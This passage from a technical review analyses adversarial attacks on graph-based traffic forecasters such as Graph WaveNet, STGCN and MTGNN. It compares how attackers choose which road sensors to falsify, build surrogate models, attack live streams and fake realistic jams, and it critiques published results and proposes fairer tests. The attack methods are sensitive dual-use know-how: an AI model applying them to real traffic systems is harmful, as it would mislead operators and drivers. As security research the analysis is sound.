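Liu and colleagues also ran the grey-box attack with PEMS-BAY data on STGCN, ASTGCN and MTGNN. ASTGCN uses attention over space and time, and MTGNN learns its connections from the data without needing a road graph. The table gives the result of the stronger attack on each model, which was STPGD for Graph WaveNet and STMIM for the rest. The last column applies the inequality above.

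| Forecaster | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Rise over clean | Local MAE | Minimum share of the change outside the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 6.13 | 211% | 5.16 | 41% |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 10.26 | 262% | 8.73 | 46% |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.29 | 124% | 3.18 | 0% |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 16.03 | 645% | 15.90 | 54% |

If the attack shifts every reading from the 32 victim sensors by the full 40 mph, the average change over all the input readings is 3.9 mph. ASTGCN's forecasts changed by less than that, and the whole change could have been in the forecasts for the victims themselves. MTGNN's forecasts changed by four times as much, so it amplified the false readings. This may be because its learned connections can give a few sensors influence over the entire network, but Graph WaveNet also learns connections and amplified the readings far less. The forecaster's design clearly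 matters, but four models are too few to show which feature makes a model fragile.

Two STGCN entries in the published table must be wrong. The table lists the attacked global RMSE as 5.1708, exactly the clean value, for both STPGD and STMIM. An RMSE cannot be smaller than the MAE of the same forecasts, and the attacked MAEs are 9.34 for STPGD and 10.26 for STMIM. The attacked RMSE also cannot differ from the local RMSE by more than the clean RMSE, so the correct value for STPGD is between 9.6 and 20.0 mph. For STMIM, this limit and the MAE put the correct value between 10.3 and 20.2 mph.

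## How much does the choice of sensors matter?

An attacker usually gains little by carefully choosing which 32 of the 325 sensors on PEMS-BAY to falsify if the goal is to worsen forecasts across the whole network. When Liu and colleagues attacked Graph WaveNet in 2022, random sensors did 88 to 94% as much damage as the sensors TDNS picked, provided the attack computed the false readings the same way. The choice matters more when the attacker controls only one sensor, or when a few sensors have unusual influence over the forecasting model.

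### Better sensors or better false readings?

The main results from 2022 suggest a larger advantage. Liu and colleagues compared TDNS with eight baselines, which combined four ways of choosing sensors (random, degree, betweenness and PageRank) with either ordinary PGD or MIM. The best baseline raised the hour-ahead MAE on PEMS-BAY to 5.53 mph, while TDNS with STPGD raised it to 6.13 mph. But only the TDNS attacks used an optimiser restricted to the victim sensors, so the gap could come from the choice of sensors or from the false readings.

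An ablation, which replaces one part of a method at a time, helps to separate the two. The table gives the MAE under attack in mph (without an attack it is 1.98). The value for random sensors with ordinary PGD comes from the main results.

| Victim sensors | Ordinary PGD | STPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.99 | 5.90 |
| TDNS | 4.60 | 6.13 |

Switching from ordinary PGD to STPGD increases the damage by 0.91 mph with random sensors and by 1.54 mph with TDNS's sensors. Switching from random sensors to TDNS's has a smaller effect, increasing the damage by 0.23 mph with STPGD and reducing it by 0.39 mph with ordinary PGD. Random sensors with STPGD also beat all eight baselines.

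Ordinary PGD does worse because it computes false readings as if all 325 sensors were under attack, but the attacker uses only the readings for the 32 victims. Suppose a forecast is the average of five sensors' readings, capped at 70 mph, and the true speed is 50 mph at every sensor. The attack takes up to five steps, each raising the readings by 8 mph. If PGD raises all five readings together, the forecast reaches the cap at the third step, the gradient falls to zero and the readings stop at 74 mph. An attacker who controls only one sensor then raises the forecast by 4.8 mph by reporting 74 mph instead of 50. STPGD raises only that sensor's reading, so the forecast stays below the cap. The reading rises at all five steps, reaching 90 mph, and the forecast rises by 8 mph.

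Forecasts near influential sensors would reach such limits sooner, which may be why TDNS did worse than random choice with ordinary PGD. That result may also be due to chance. The four other rules, all with ordinary PGD, gave errors from 4.86 to 5.16 mph, and this 0.30 mph range is larger than the 0.23 mph that TDNS gained in the ablation.

On METR-LA, TDNS had almost no advantage in MAE, even with the better optimiser. With STPGD, its MAE was 7.72 mph, lower than that of all four rules with ordinary PGD (7.86 to 7.90). With momentum, its MAE was 7.94 mph, 0.04 mph above the best baseline. Both TDNS attacks had a higher RMSE than every baseline, so they caused more very large errors.

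### The same optimiser for every rule

Tests in which every rule used the same optimiser give a fairer comparison. The table shows Graph WaveNet's MAE under attack in the white-box and black-box tests from 2022 and in the white-box tests from the 2023 follow-up by Liu and colleagues. Speeds are in mph and flows in vehicles per five minutes.

| Test | Random | PageRank | Betweenness | Degree | TDNS |
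|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY, 10% of sensors, white-box (2022) | 6.15 | 6.16 | 6.17 | 6.15 | 6.47 |
| PEMS-BAY, 10% of sensors, black-box (2022) | 4.24 | 4.47 | 4.49 | 4.36 | 4.56 |
| PEMS-BAY, 20% of sensors (2023) | 6.42 | 6.46 | 6.45 | 6.44 | 7.82 |
| PeMS-D4 flow, 20% of sensors (2023) | 84.8 | 85.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 106.2 |

The 2022 paper prints the white-box figures twice, once as PGD and once as STPGD. Each version uses the same name for all five rules, so the comparison between them seems fair either way.

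In the 2022 white-box test, random choice and the three map-based rules came within 0.03 mph of each other, so using the road map didn't help. TDNS did 0.30 mph better than the best of them. This gain is small but over ten times the spread among the other four, so it is probably real on this particular trained model. In the black-box test, where TDNS ranked the sensors with a surrogate model, its lead over betweenness shrank to 0.08 mph.

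The 2023 results are the best evidence for TDNS. It beat random choice by 1.40 mph on PEMS-BAY and 21.4 vehicles on PeMS-D4, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.74 to 0.82 mph and 8 to 14 vehicles. If the runs were independent, both gaps are about three times their standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages), so they are unlikely to be due to chance. On ASTGCN, TDNS reached 120.2 vehicles against 111.9 for random choice, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors.

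TDNS's advantage over random choice differed in size between the two studies. The rise over the clean error was 8% larger with TDNS than with random choice in the 2022 white-box test, and 30% larger on PEMS-BAY in 2023. The 2023 attacker could perturb twice as many sensors, but Liu and colleagues had found in 2022 that TDNS's advantage shrinks as the attacker perturbs more sensors. They trained the models separately for each study, so the advantage may vary a lot from one trained model to another.

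### Some forecasters have weak points and others don't

In 2022, Liu and colleagues also tested the rules on three other forecasting models. The table gives hour-ahead MAE in mph on PEMS-BAY with the readings from 10% of the sensors falsified. The TDNS attack used STPGD, and the others used ordinary PGD.

| Forecaster | Clean | Random | PageRank | Betweenness | Degree | TDNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
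| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 4.86 | 5.16 | 4.91 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 6.97 | 6.39 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 4.80 | 5.65 | 4.93 | 14.96 |

For ASTGCN, all the selection rules gave the same result to within 0.04 mph. As calculated earlier, the changes in its forecasts could all be at the victim sensors. If a false reading spoils only the forecast for its own sensor, attacking any 32 sensors would do about the same damage, whichever rule selects them.

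On STGCN, the choice of sensors clearly mattered, but the attacker did not need gradients to choose well. PageRank did more than twice as much damage as random choice with the same optimiser, and it beat TDNS even though TDNS had the better optimiser. TDNS with momentum did better than both, at 10.26 mph. STGCN passes information only along the links of a fixed road graph, so it makes sense that a ranking from that graph would work. Degree did much worse than PageRank, which is odd because the two usually rank sensors in a similar order when most links run both ways. PageRank's large lead did not recur in the 2023 tests of STGCN on PeMS-D4, where PageRank reached 94.3 vehicles, degree 94.9 and random choice 88.6. The TDNS figure for that test is identical to the betweenness figure, so it must be a copying error.

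TDNS's large lead on MTGNN could partly reflect weaker false readings in the baselines. On Graph WaveNet, switching from ordinary PGD to STPGD increased the damage by 30% for random sensors and by 59% for TDNS's sensors. Adding 59% to the damage from the best MTGNN baseline (random choice with MIM, at 5.77 mph) would bring it to only 7.9 mph. STPGD therefore probably explains a minor part of the gap, unless it helps far more on MTGNN than on Graph WaveNet. Testing random sensors with STPGD on MTGNN would settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

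Choosing sensors by PageRank or degree worked less well against MTGNN than choosing them at random. This may be because MTGNN learns its own connections between sensors, so a major junction on the map may not be important to the model. Gradients depend on the connections the model uses, so they can show where it is vulnerable.

The forecast horizon matters in a similar way. These are the results for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, in mph.

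| Minutes ahead | Random, ordinary PGD | Best map-based rule, ordinary PGD | TDNS, STPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| 15 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 30 | 3.43 | 3.47 | 4.66 |
| 45 | 3.68 | 3.73 | 5.29 |
| 60 | 4.99 | 5.16 | 6.13 |

Up to 15 minutes ahead, the choice of sensors and optimiser made little difference, and at 15 minutes choosing sensors by degree did slightly better than TDNS. As with ASTGCN, most of the damage at these horizons may stay at the attacked sensors, which would make every sensor about equally useful to the attacker. At 30 minutes and beyond, the TDNS attack was ahead by 1.0 to 1.6 mph. The ablation suggests that most of this lead comes from the optimiser, at least at the one-hour horizon.

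### One sensor or many

The choice matters most when the attacker can perturb only one sensor. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* tested this in 2021 on forecasts 15 minutes ahead for 200 sensors, with changes of up to 15 km/h. The table gives the rise in mean absolute percentage error across the network, as a share of the error without an attack.

| Sensor and false readings | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
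|---|---|---|---|
| Searched sensor, optimised readings | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Highest-degree sensor, optimised readings | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Searched sensor, random noise | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On STGCN, attacking the sensor chosen by the genetic search raised the error by more than 30% at 17 sensors, compared with only three for the highest-degree sensor. The search used validation data and the attack used separate test data, so the advantage does not come from choosing and scoring the sensor on the same traffic. Checking every sensor in turn found the same one but took 1,795 seconds, compared with 1,104 for the genetic search.

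The study shows that degree is a poor guide to which sensor to perturb, but it has no baseline with a randomly chosen sensor, so it doesn't show how much a search improves on random choice. It attributes degree's poor performance to graph layers averaging over neighbours, which dilutes a false reading more when the sensor has many neighbours with true readings. Perturbing the sensor with the highest weighted centrality (the total weight of its links) did even worse on STGCN, at 3.2%.

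Choosing sensors well matters less as the budget grows. Suppose, for example, that perturbing any one of 5 of the 325 sensors does 10 units of damage, perturbing any one of the other 320 does 1 unit, and the effects add up.

| Number of victims | 1 | 32 | 65 | 130 | 325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the best set | 10 | 77 | 110 | 175 | 370 |
| Average damage from a random set | 1.1 | 36 | 74 | 148 | 370 |
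| Ratio | 8.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

After taking the five influential sensors, the attacker has to fill the set with ordinary ones, and a larger random set is more likely to include some of the influential ones. Choosing sensors should therefore have less advantage over picking them at random as the set grows. The attacks on 32 sensors in 2022 fit this pattern, but the large advantage with 65 sensors in 2023 does not.

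Overlap between the victims' neighbors can shrink the advantage further. Ten victims with seven links each can reach 70 other sensors if they are far apart. If they all belong to a tight group of 20 sensors, they reach only the other ten. A rule that scores sensors one at a time may pick all its victims from such a group, while random choice tends to spread them out.

How a study counts the budget also affects the ranking. Zhu and colleagues weighted each sensor by its degree, so the budget covers fewer sensors when the highest-degree ones are picked, however influential each one is. Liu and colleagues counted every sensor equally.

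### Attacking the selected sensors' own forecasts

In July 2026, Zhang concluded that the choice of sensors matters less than the size of the changes, the number of optimisation steps and the share of the network the attacker can observe. Zhang compared attacks on five sensors chosen by degree, by gradient saliency, along a connected corridor or at random. The table gives the MAE under each attack in mph.

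| Selection rule | Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, METR-LA | STGCN, PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |
| Degree | 9.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 13.4 |
| Saliency | 8.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| Corridor | 8.0 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 |

Choosing sensors by degree and choosing them at random each beat saliency in three of the four settings. These figures contradict Zhang's description of saliency as the strongest way to choose a few sensors.

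These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because they measure error only at the falsified sensors, while the studies from 2021 to 2023 measured damage across the network. Each rule chose which sensors to falsify, so changing the rule also changed where the error was measured. The test therefore compares how easily an attacker can spoil the selected sensors' own forecasts. The clean error may also differ between the selected groups, and Zhang doesn't report it for each one.

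The five-sensor road from earlier shows how the best sensors to perturb can depend on which of the two goals the attacker has. The attacker lowers two sensors' readings by 30 mph, and the model has two averaging layers.

| Falsified sensors | Total error on the road (mph) | Average error at the two falsified sensors (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| B and D | 68.3 | 15.0 |
| A and E | 48.3 | 12.5 |

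Falsifying B and D does the most damage overall. Falsifying A and B does the most damage to the pair's own forecasts, because they are neighbours and each false reading reinforces the other. Sensors with many links are often close together in dense parts of the network, so this reinforcement might explain why choosing sensors by degree worked well in Zhang's test but badly in the single-sensor attack, where the victim had no falsified neighbours.

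Zhang gives no measure of spread for this comparison, and the variation may be large. For STGCN on METR-LA, the attacked error of a five-sensor corridor is 38.3 mph in this comparison but 27.0 mph in Zhang's main test of attacks with a fixed bound. The two tests may have used different corridors or settings, but that 11.3 mph gap is far larger than the 1.9 mph between degree and saliency for the same forecaster and data. The evidence is enough to show that saliency has no reliable advantage for this goal, but not that degree is better.

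### Degree in an attack on the graph

Degree also did well in a different kind of attack. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, left the readings alone and added fake nodes to the graph, joined to the real sensors by weighted links. If $A$ is the original table of link weights and $A_v$ holds the weights between real sensors and fake nodes, the forecaster receives

$$A_p = \begin{pmatrix} A & A_v \\ A_v^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

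The attacker must choose how to divide a limited amount of weight among the sensors. The degree rule weights each sensor in proportion to its degree, while Kohli and Sikdar's own method derives the weights from the model's outputs. The table gives the rise in STGCN's MAE over a one-hour forecast, for the largest of three budgets. PEMSD7(M) and PEMSD7(L) are two further Californian speed datasets, with 228 and 1,026 sensors.

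| Dataset | Clean MAE | Kohli and Sikdar's method | Random weights | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 1.79 | +0.83 | +0.46 | +1.12 | +0.19 |
| PEMSD7(M) | 3.24 | +5.16 | +3.48 | +4.92 | +1.97 |
| PEMSD7(L) | 3.49 | +2.28 | +5.21 | +6.22 | +2.09 |

Choosing sensors by degree came first on two datasets and a close second on the third. On PEMSD7(L), random weights did more than twice as much damage as the method of Kohli and Sikdar, who write that it does better than random perturbations.

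These results give little evidence about which sensors to falsify. The degree rule here spreads weight over every sensor instead of picking a few, and it changes how the forecaster mixes true readings. A sensor with many links could be a good place to attach a fake node but a poor place for a false reading, because its neighbours' true readings would dilute the false one.

### What a fair test would need

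To measure how much sensor selection matters, researchers would have to change only the victim sensors. For every selection rule, they would use STPGD to attack the same trained forecasters, with the same perturbation bound and the same random noise in the surrogate labels. They would run each attack until the damage levels off, which took 20 to 40 steps in Zhang's experiments, compared with the five steps that Liu and colleagues used.

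Attacking the same models with both rules matters because trained models vary so much in how fragile they are. Suppose the true difference between two rules is 0.3 mph and the attacked error has a standard deviation of 0.8 mph between training runs, about the level in the 2023 study. With separate models for each rule, researchers would need around 110 models per rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both rules attack the same models, the variation in overall fragility cancels out. If the difference between the rules then has a standard deviation of only 0.2 mph across models, about six models would be enough.

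The test needs many random sets of sensors, perhaps 100 for each budget, to show how much the damage varies by chance and how many random sets a given rule beats. It would also need an estimate of the best possible set. Researchers can find the best single sensor by trying them all. For 32 sensors, they could build a set greedily, adding the sensor that increases the measured damage most at each step. On PEMS-BAY this takes 9,904 trials, or roughly a day of computing at the speed of the full search in the 2021 study, which took about nine seconds per sensor.

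With $D$ for the rise in forecast error, the value of a selection rule is then

$$v = \frac{D_{\text{rule}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{best}} - D_{\text{random}}}.$$

A rule with $v = 0$ is no better than random choice, and one with $v = 1$ matches the best set the search found. If $D_{\text{best}}$ is barely above $D_{\text{random}}$, as may be the case for ASTGCN, no rule can help much, and $v$ has little meaning.

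Researchers must score every rule on the same forecasts. To measure how well false readings spread, they could set aside in advance a group of sensors that no rule may choose, and score only the forecasts for those sensors. They could report the network-wide error and the error on a fixed corridor separately. The test should cover attacks on anywhere from one sensor to 40% of the network, forecasts from five minutes to an hour ahead, and forecasting models with fixed and learned connections, because existing results differ in all of these respects.

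The same set-up could show whether TDNS gains anything by re-ranking sensors as traffic changes. Researchers would attack the morning peak three times, using sensors ranked on that morning's traffic, sensors ranked on midday traffic, and one fixed list for the whole day. If all three attacks do the same damage, the attacker can rank the sensors once and keep the list.

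## What could a real attacker see, control and want?

The attacks from 2021 to 2023 mostly assume an attacker who sees every sensor, falsifies many of them and wants to worsen forecasts across the whole network. In July 2026, Zhang argued that a real attacker would know little about the forecaster, control only a few sensors, see only part of the network, want to change the forecast for a particular road, and need false readings that look plausible. The table compares these five conditions with the assumptions behind the two main earlier methods for attacking many sensors.

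| | Diffusion attack (2021) | TDNS with STPGD (2022) | Proposed limit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Its outputs, from about 60,000 queries | All its parameters | A surrogate model or a limited number of queries |
| Sensors falsified | As many as a budget weighted by links allows | 10% of the network | A few |
| Readings seen | All | All | Some |
| Goal | Lower speed forecasts across the network | Larger errors across the network | Wrong forecasts for chosen roads |
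| False readings | Between zero and 1.5 times the true speed | Within half the full speed range of the true value | Physically possible, and consistent with nearby and recent readings |

Zhang criticises earlier studies for letting the attacker control a large share of the sensors. The criticism is fair for Liu and colleagues' work, in which the attacker could falsify the readings of 32 sensors on PEMS-BAY in 2022 and 65 in the 2023 follow-up. But *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* had already limited the attacker to one sensor in 2021, though that attacker knew the whole model.

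The formula that Zhu and colleagues used already allows for the local goal. It gives each sensor's forecast a weight $w_i$, so an attacker who cares about only five sensors can set those sensors' weights to 1 and all the others to 0. They set every weight to 1 in their experiments, but they did describe attackers with narrower aims, such as ride-hailing drivers who report false positions and speeds to get more orders and emptier roads.

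Zhang's framework covers attackers with and without control of the target road's own sensors, but in the published results the attacker always controls them. This makes the attack much easier, because a sensor's forecast depends heavily on its own readings. An attacker who could reach only the surrounding sensors would have to rely on errors spreading through the graph, and Zhang gives no separate results for that case.

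### False data in real traffic systems

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert walked slowly down a street with a handcart holding 99 smartphones running Google Maps. As Zhu and colleagues recount, Google Maps counted the phones as 99 slow vehicles and showed the empty street as congested. Weckert needed no knowledge of Google's model. The false data probably worked because they were consistent, with every phone moving along the same street at the same low speed.

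Services that collect data from their users are especially exposed. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any malicious or hacked user can send false data to the server. Falsifying a roadside sensor's readings is harder, because the attacker needs access to the equipment or to the network that carries the readings.

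Zhang also cites a 2018 study by Chen, Yin and colleagues, in which false data from connected vehicles caused a traffic signal control system to create congestion. Connected vehicles report their own positions and speeds, and the system relied on these reports.

Both cases show that a traffic system can accept false data and act on it, but neither is a clear example of an attack on a graph-based forecaster. Weckert's phones changed the map of current traffic, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is unclear which model Google Maps uses. For fixed road sensors, Zhang relies on research into interference with sensors in general, including those in temperature controls. This research makes tampering plausible, but it does not show how many road sensors one attacker could reach.

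### Guessing the readings the attacker cannot see

An attacker who sees only some of the sensors has to estimate the other readings before computing gradients. The simpler of the two methods that Zhang tested fills the gaps as smoothly as possible. It keeps the observed readings fixed and chooses the missing values $z_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} a_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all links and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between sensors $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, every missing value is the weighted mean of its neighbours' values. The other method trains a graph neural network to predict hidden readings from the visible ones.

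On the five-sensor road from earlier, suppose the attacker sees 60 mph at A and 20 mph at E. With equal link weights, the smooth estimates at B, C and D are 50, 40 and 30 mph. If traffic actually flows at 60 mph as far as D, then slows abruptly for a queue before E, those estimates are too low by 10, 20 and 30 mph. Smooth interpolation is least accurate at the edges of jams, where an attacker may most want to know the speeds.

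Zhang found that attacks did more damage when the attacker saw a larger share of the network, and concluded that the quality of the attacker's estimates of unseen readings is a greater limit than access to the model. But Zhang also found that attacks using estimated readings matched those using full observation when the attacker had a surrogate model, which suggests that the estimates were not much of a limit in that test. This makes sense for an attack on the target road's own sensors, since the attacker can read any sensor they control and needs to estimate only the others.

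### Readings arrive one at a time

Zhang's five limits do not include time. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) emphasizes three constraints on an attacker who targets a forecaster while it is running. Successive inputs overlap, the attacker cannot change past readings, and future values are unknown. The forecasters in that paper predict how much capacity a mobile phone network will need, but the same constraints apply to road traffic forecasting.

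Because each road reading feeds into 12 forecasts, a live attacker has to choose one false value $x'_t$ that works well for all of them:

$$\max_{x'_t}\ \sum_{k=0}^{11} L\big(f_\theta(x_{t+k-11}, \dots, x'_t, \dots, x_{t+k}),\ Y_{t+k}\big),$$

where $Y_{t+k}$ is the traffic in the hour after time $t+k$. At time $t$, the attacker knows neither that traffic nor the later readings that will join $x'_t$ in the input. STPGD avoids this problem only by rewriting past readings.

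A live attack also builds up slowly, because replacing all 12 of a victim's readings takes almost an hour. If every reading had the same influence, the attack would start at a twelfth of full strength and average 54% of full strength over the first 12 forecasts.

Miermont and colleagues tested a simple attack that meets all three constraints. At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and queries the forecaster three times, with the current reading unchanged, raised by a fixed amount, and lowered by the same amount. The attacker then submits whichever version gives the highest expected loss. The forecasters took six readings as input and predicted one step ahead.

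On mobile traffic from central Milan, changes equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the average loss from 0.13 to 0.31. On a second dataset, from 5G networks, the loss rose only to 0.23. These figures are not comparable with MAE, because the loss function heavily penalizes providing too little capacity. They also depend on how well the attacker can predict traffic. Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's predictions by adding random noise to the true future values.

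In Milan, an attacker who knew the true future values would have raised the loss 3.1 times instead of 2.4 times, so studies that assume this knowledge can overstate the damage. Knowing the future values made much less difference in the road tests by Liu and colleagues, probably because the changes to the readings were much larger.

In Milan, the damage was greatest in the first forecast after the last false reading, was still noticeable in the second, and then faded as true readings replaced the false ones.

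### Attacking through a surrogate model

An attacker without access to the forecaster first has to build a surrogate model. Liu and colleagues suggest building it from the training data or query results, and Zhang assumes that the attacker trains it on public data.

The linear approximation used earlier shows what the surrogate has to get right. Let $g_j$ be the true gradient for reading $j$ and $\hat{g}_j$ the surrogate's gradient. An attacker who moves every reading by $\varepsilon$ in the direction the surrogate indicates raises the real model's loss by

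$$\varepsilon \sum_j g_j\, \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_j) = \varepsilon\,(2p - 1)\sum_j |g_j|,$$

where $p$ is the share of the total $\sum_j |g_j|$ that comes from readings where the two gradients have the same sign. If the signs agree only by chance, $p$ is 0.5 and the attack achieves nothing on average. If $p$ is 0.81, it achieves 62% of the full effect. That is the share of the grey-box damage that Liu and colleagues achieved with their surrogate, although their changes were too large for the approximation to be exact. The surrogate does not need to be a good forecaster, as long as it shows which way to push the readings that matter most.

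*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), which tested classifiers, attributes transfer mainly to the target model's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Zhang computed attacks on each of five forecasters and tried them on the other four, using three datasets. Every combination raised the error on the target corridor, though by less than an attack computed on the target model itself. The increases were largest for DCRNN and on the PeMS-D4 flow data. White-box attacks were also especially damaging in those cases, which fits the idea that the target's own vulnerability matters.

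An attacker who wants to fake a jam may not need a surrogate. Forecasters generally respond to lower speeds by predicting lower speeds, so it is obvious which way to change most readings. A useful baseline attack would set every sensor reading on the corridor to 30 mph. Zhang does not report such a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage requires optimisation.

### False readings that end up in the training data

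Operators update forecasters with recent data, so false readings can enter the training data and affect a model long after the attack. The attack is then data poisoning, which can be confused with attacks that only change the model's inputs at prediction time. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe the attacks by Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues as poisoning, although neither changes the training data.

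Wang and colleagues studied attackers who want to produce a particular model instead of a generally bad one. Let $\bar{x}$ be the true training data, $S(x)$ the model that results from training on data $x$, and $y^*$ the model the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_x\ |S(x) - y^*| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \bar{x}\| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ limits the changes to the data. The usual approach is to follow the gradient of $S(x)$, but the gradient may not exist if the model has to obey constraints, such as upper and lower limits on the length of a green light.

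Their solution uses slopes in one direction at a time. In their simplest example, the trained model is $|x|$ and the attacker wants to maximise $x + 2|x|$, starting from $x = 0$. The function has a corner there, so it has no gradient. But a small step to the right raises it by three times the step's length, and a small step to the left raises it by only the step's length, so the attacker should go right. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeating such steps leads to any attainable target model. They demonstrated the method in a simulation of lane-change detection, with an attacker who knows the model and all its training data. The method is for convex models, so it doesn't cover the deep networks that forecast traffic.

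A separate 2025 study by members of the same group examines poisoning attacks on traffic forecasters and whether they transfer between models. Zhang cites it as evidence that an attacker does not need to know the forecaster, but it supports that point only indirectly. In poisoning, transfer means that data designed to corrupt one model also corrupts another model trained on it, whereas in Zhang's attacks both models were already trained on true data.

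False readings designed to spoil today's forecasts may do little harm when a model is later trained on them. Miermont and colleagues retrained their forecasters entirely on attacked data and tested them on clean data. When the changes equalled 20% of peak traffic, training on random changes raised the loss by 0.25, but training on the attack that used accurate traffic estimates raised it by only 0.02. They suggest that well-aimed changes follow a regular pattern, which the model can learn without losing accuracy on clean data.

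### A false jam on five connected sensors

Zhang's main attack tries to make the model forecast congestion on a corridor of five connected sensors. The attacker picks a low target speed and adjusts the sensor readings in small gradient steps until the model's forecasts approach it. Because the jam is invented, the attacker does not need to know the future traffic.

Three penalties are meant to make the false readings look like real congestion. They discourage a large total change, disagreement between neighbouring sensors, and abrupt changes over time. The neighbour penalty adds up the gaps between each sensor's reading and its neighbours' average. The table applies this penalty to the five-sensor road. In the first three rows, the true speed is 60 mph.

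| Reported speeds at A, B, C, D and E (mph) | Neighbour penalty |
|---|---|
| 60, 60, 30, 60, 60 (only C is false) | 60 |
| 60, 45, 30, 45, 60 (B, C and D are false) | 45 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 (all five are false) | 0 |
| 60, 60, 30, 30, 30 (the edge of a real jam) | 30 |

The penalty falls as the attacker falsifies more of the surrounding sensors, which helps explain why the attack also changes the readings of every sensor directly linked to the corridor. But the penalty measures smoothness, which is not quite the same as realism. In the table, the edge of a real jam gets a higher penalty than a false jam that covers the whole road.

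The time penalty works in a similar way. It compares each change in speed with the change before it:

$$\sum_t |x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}|.$$

Readings of 60, 60, 30, 30, 30 and 30 mph get a penalty of 60, while a gradual slowdown of 60, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 30 mph gets 20. The penalty covers only the hour of readings in a single input, so an attacker who replaces the whole hour with 30 mph gets no penalty, even if the sensor reported 60 mph just before that hour. A live attacker cannot rewrite the past hour and would have to lower the speeds step by step.

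#### Damage to undefended forecasters

Zhang compared this attack with a bounded one, which ran PGD on the five corridor sensors with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The table shows the corridor MAE in mph, without any defence. STTN and STAGGCN are forecasters that use attention over space and time.

| Forecaster | PEMS-BAY, clean | PEMS-BAY, bounded | PEMS-BAY, false jam | METR-LA, clean | METR-LA, bounded | METR-LA, false jam |
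|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.9 | 6.1 | 41.1 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 30.5 |
| STGCN | 2.1 | 8.2 | 47.3 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| DCRNN | 2.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 3.8 | 26.4 | 41.2 |
| STTN | 2.1 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 29.3 |
| STAGGCN | 2.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 6.5 | 14.4 | 105.0 |

For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the difference could easily change a driver's route. A ten-mile trip at 68 mph takes 8.8 minutes. A forecast that is 6.1 mph too low predicts 9.7 minutes, and one 41.1 mph too low predicts 22.3 minutes. The bounded attack may not lengthen the predicted trip at all, because its objective counts errors in either direction, and forecasts that are too high on one stretch can offset forecasts that are too low on the next. For an attacker who wants drivers to avoid a road, the average signed error would measure success better than MAE.

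The false-jam attack has no fixed limit on the size of a change, while the bounded attack does, so the gap between 6.1 and 41.1 mph does not measure how much damage comes from making the readings look realistic. The bounded attack's limit in mph depends on how the model scales its inputs. If speeds from 0 to 80 mph are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.5 allows changes of up to 40 mph. If speeds are scaled in standard deviations and one standard deviation is 10 mph, the same bound allows changes of only up to 5 mph.

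The false-jam attack also controls more sensors and takes 40 gradient steps instead of 30. With about seven links per sensor on PEMS-BAY, five corridor sensors could have more than 20 neighbours outside the corridor, although sensors on the same road share many of them. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to run the attack with and without the penalties, on the same sensors and with the same limit on perturbation size. The penalties restrict the attacker, so they should reduce the damage if they have any effect.

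Some of the results are hard to reconcile with a realistic attack. An error of 105 mph is impossible if both the true speed and the forecast lie between 0 and 80 mph, so STAGGCN must have predicted negative speeds or speeds above 80 mph on METR-LA. An operator could easily reject those forecasts, even if the perturbed readings looked plausible. The readings may not have been plausible either, since Zhang's own detector distinguished them from real slowdowns almost perfectly.

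The figures in the table are also for an attacker with full access to the model, which Zhang considers unrealistic. Zhang uses them as an upper limit on what an attacker with a surrogate could do. The table is therefore a much more direct test of the local goal than of the limits on knowledge and control.

Zhang describes the false-jam attack as stronger than the bounded one. It was stronger on all the speed data, but on the PeMS-D4 flow data it did less damage to two of the five forecasters. STGCN's error reached 64.8 vehicles per five minutes under the false-jam attack and 90.5 under the bounded attack, and DCRNN's reached 102.5 and 152.7 respectively. A low target may be a poor choice for flow, because a forecast of zero is wrong only by the true flow, while a forecast that is too high can be wrong by more. Low flow is also an ambiguous sign of congestion, because few vehicles pass a sensor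 when a road is either jammed or nearly empty.

### Why a network average hides local damage

If an attack changes the forecasts for $k$ of $N$ sensors and leaves the others alone, the network-wide error rises by

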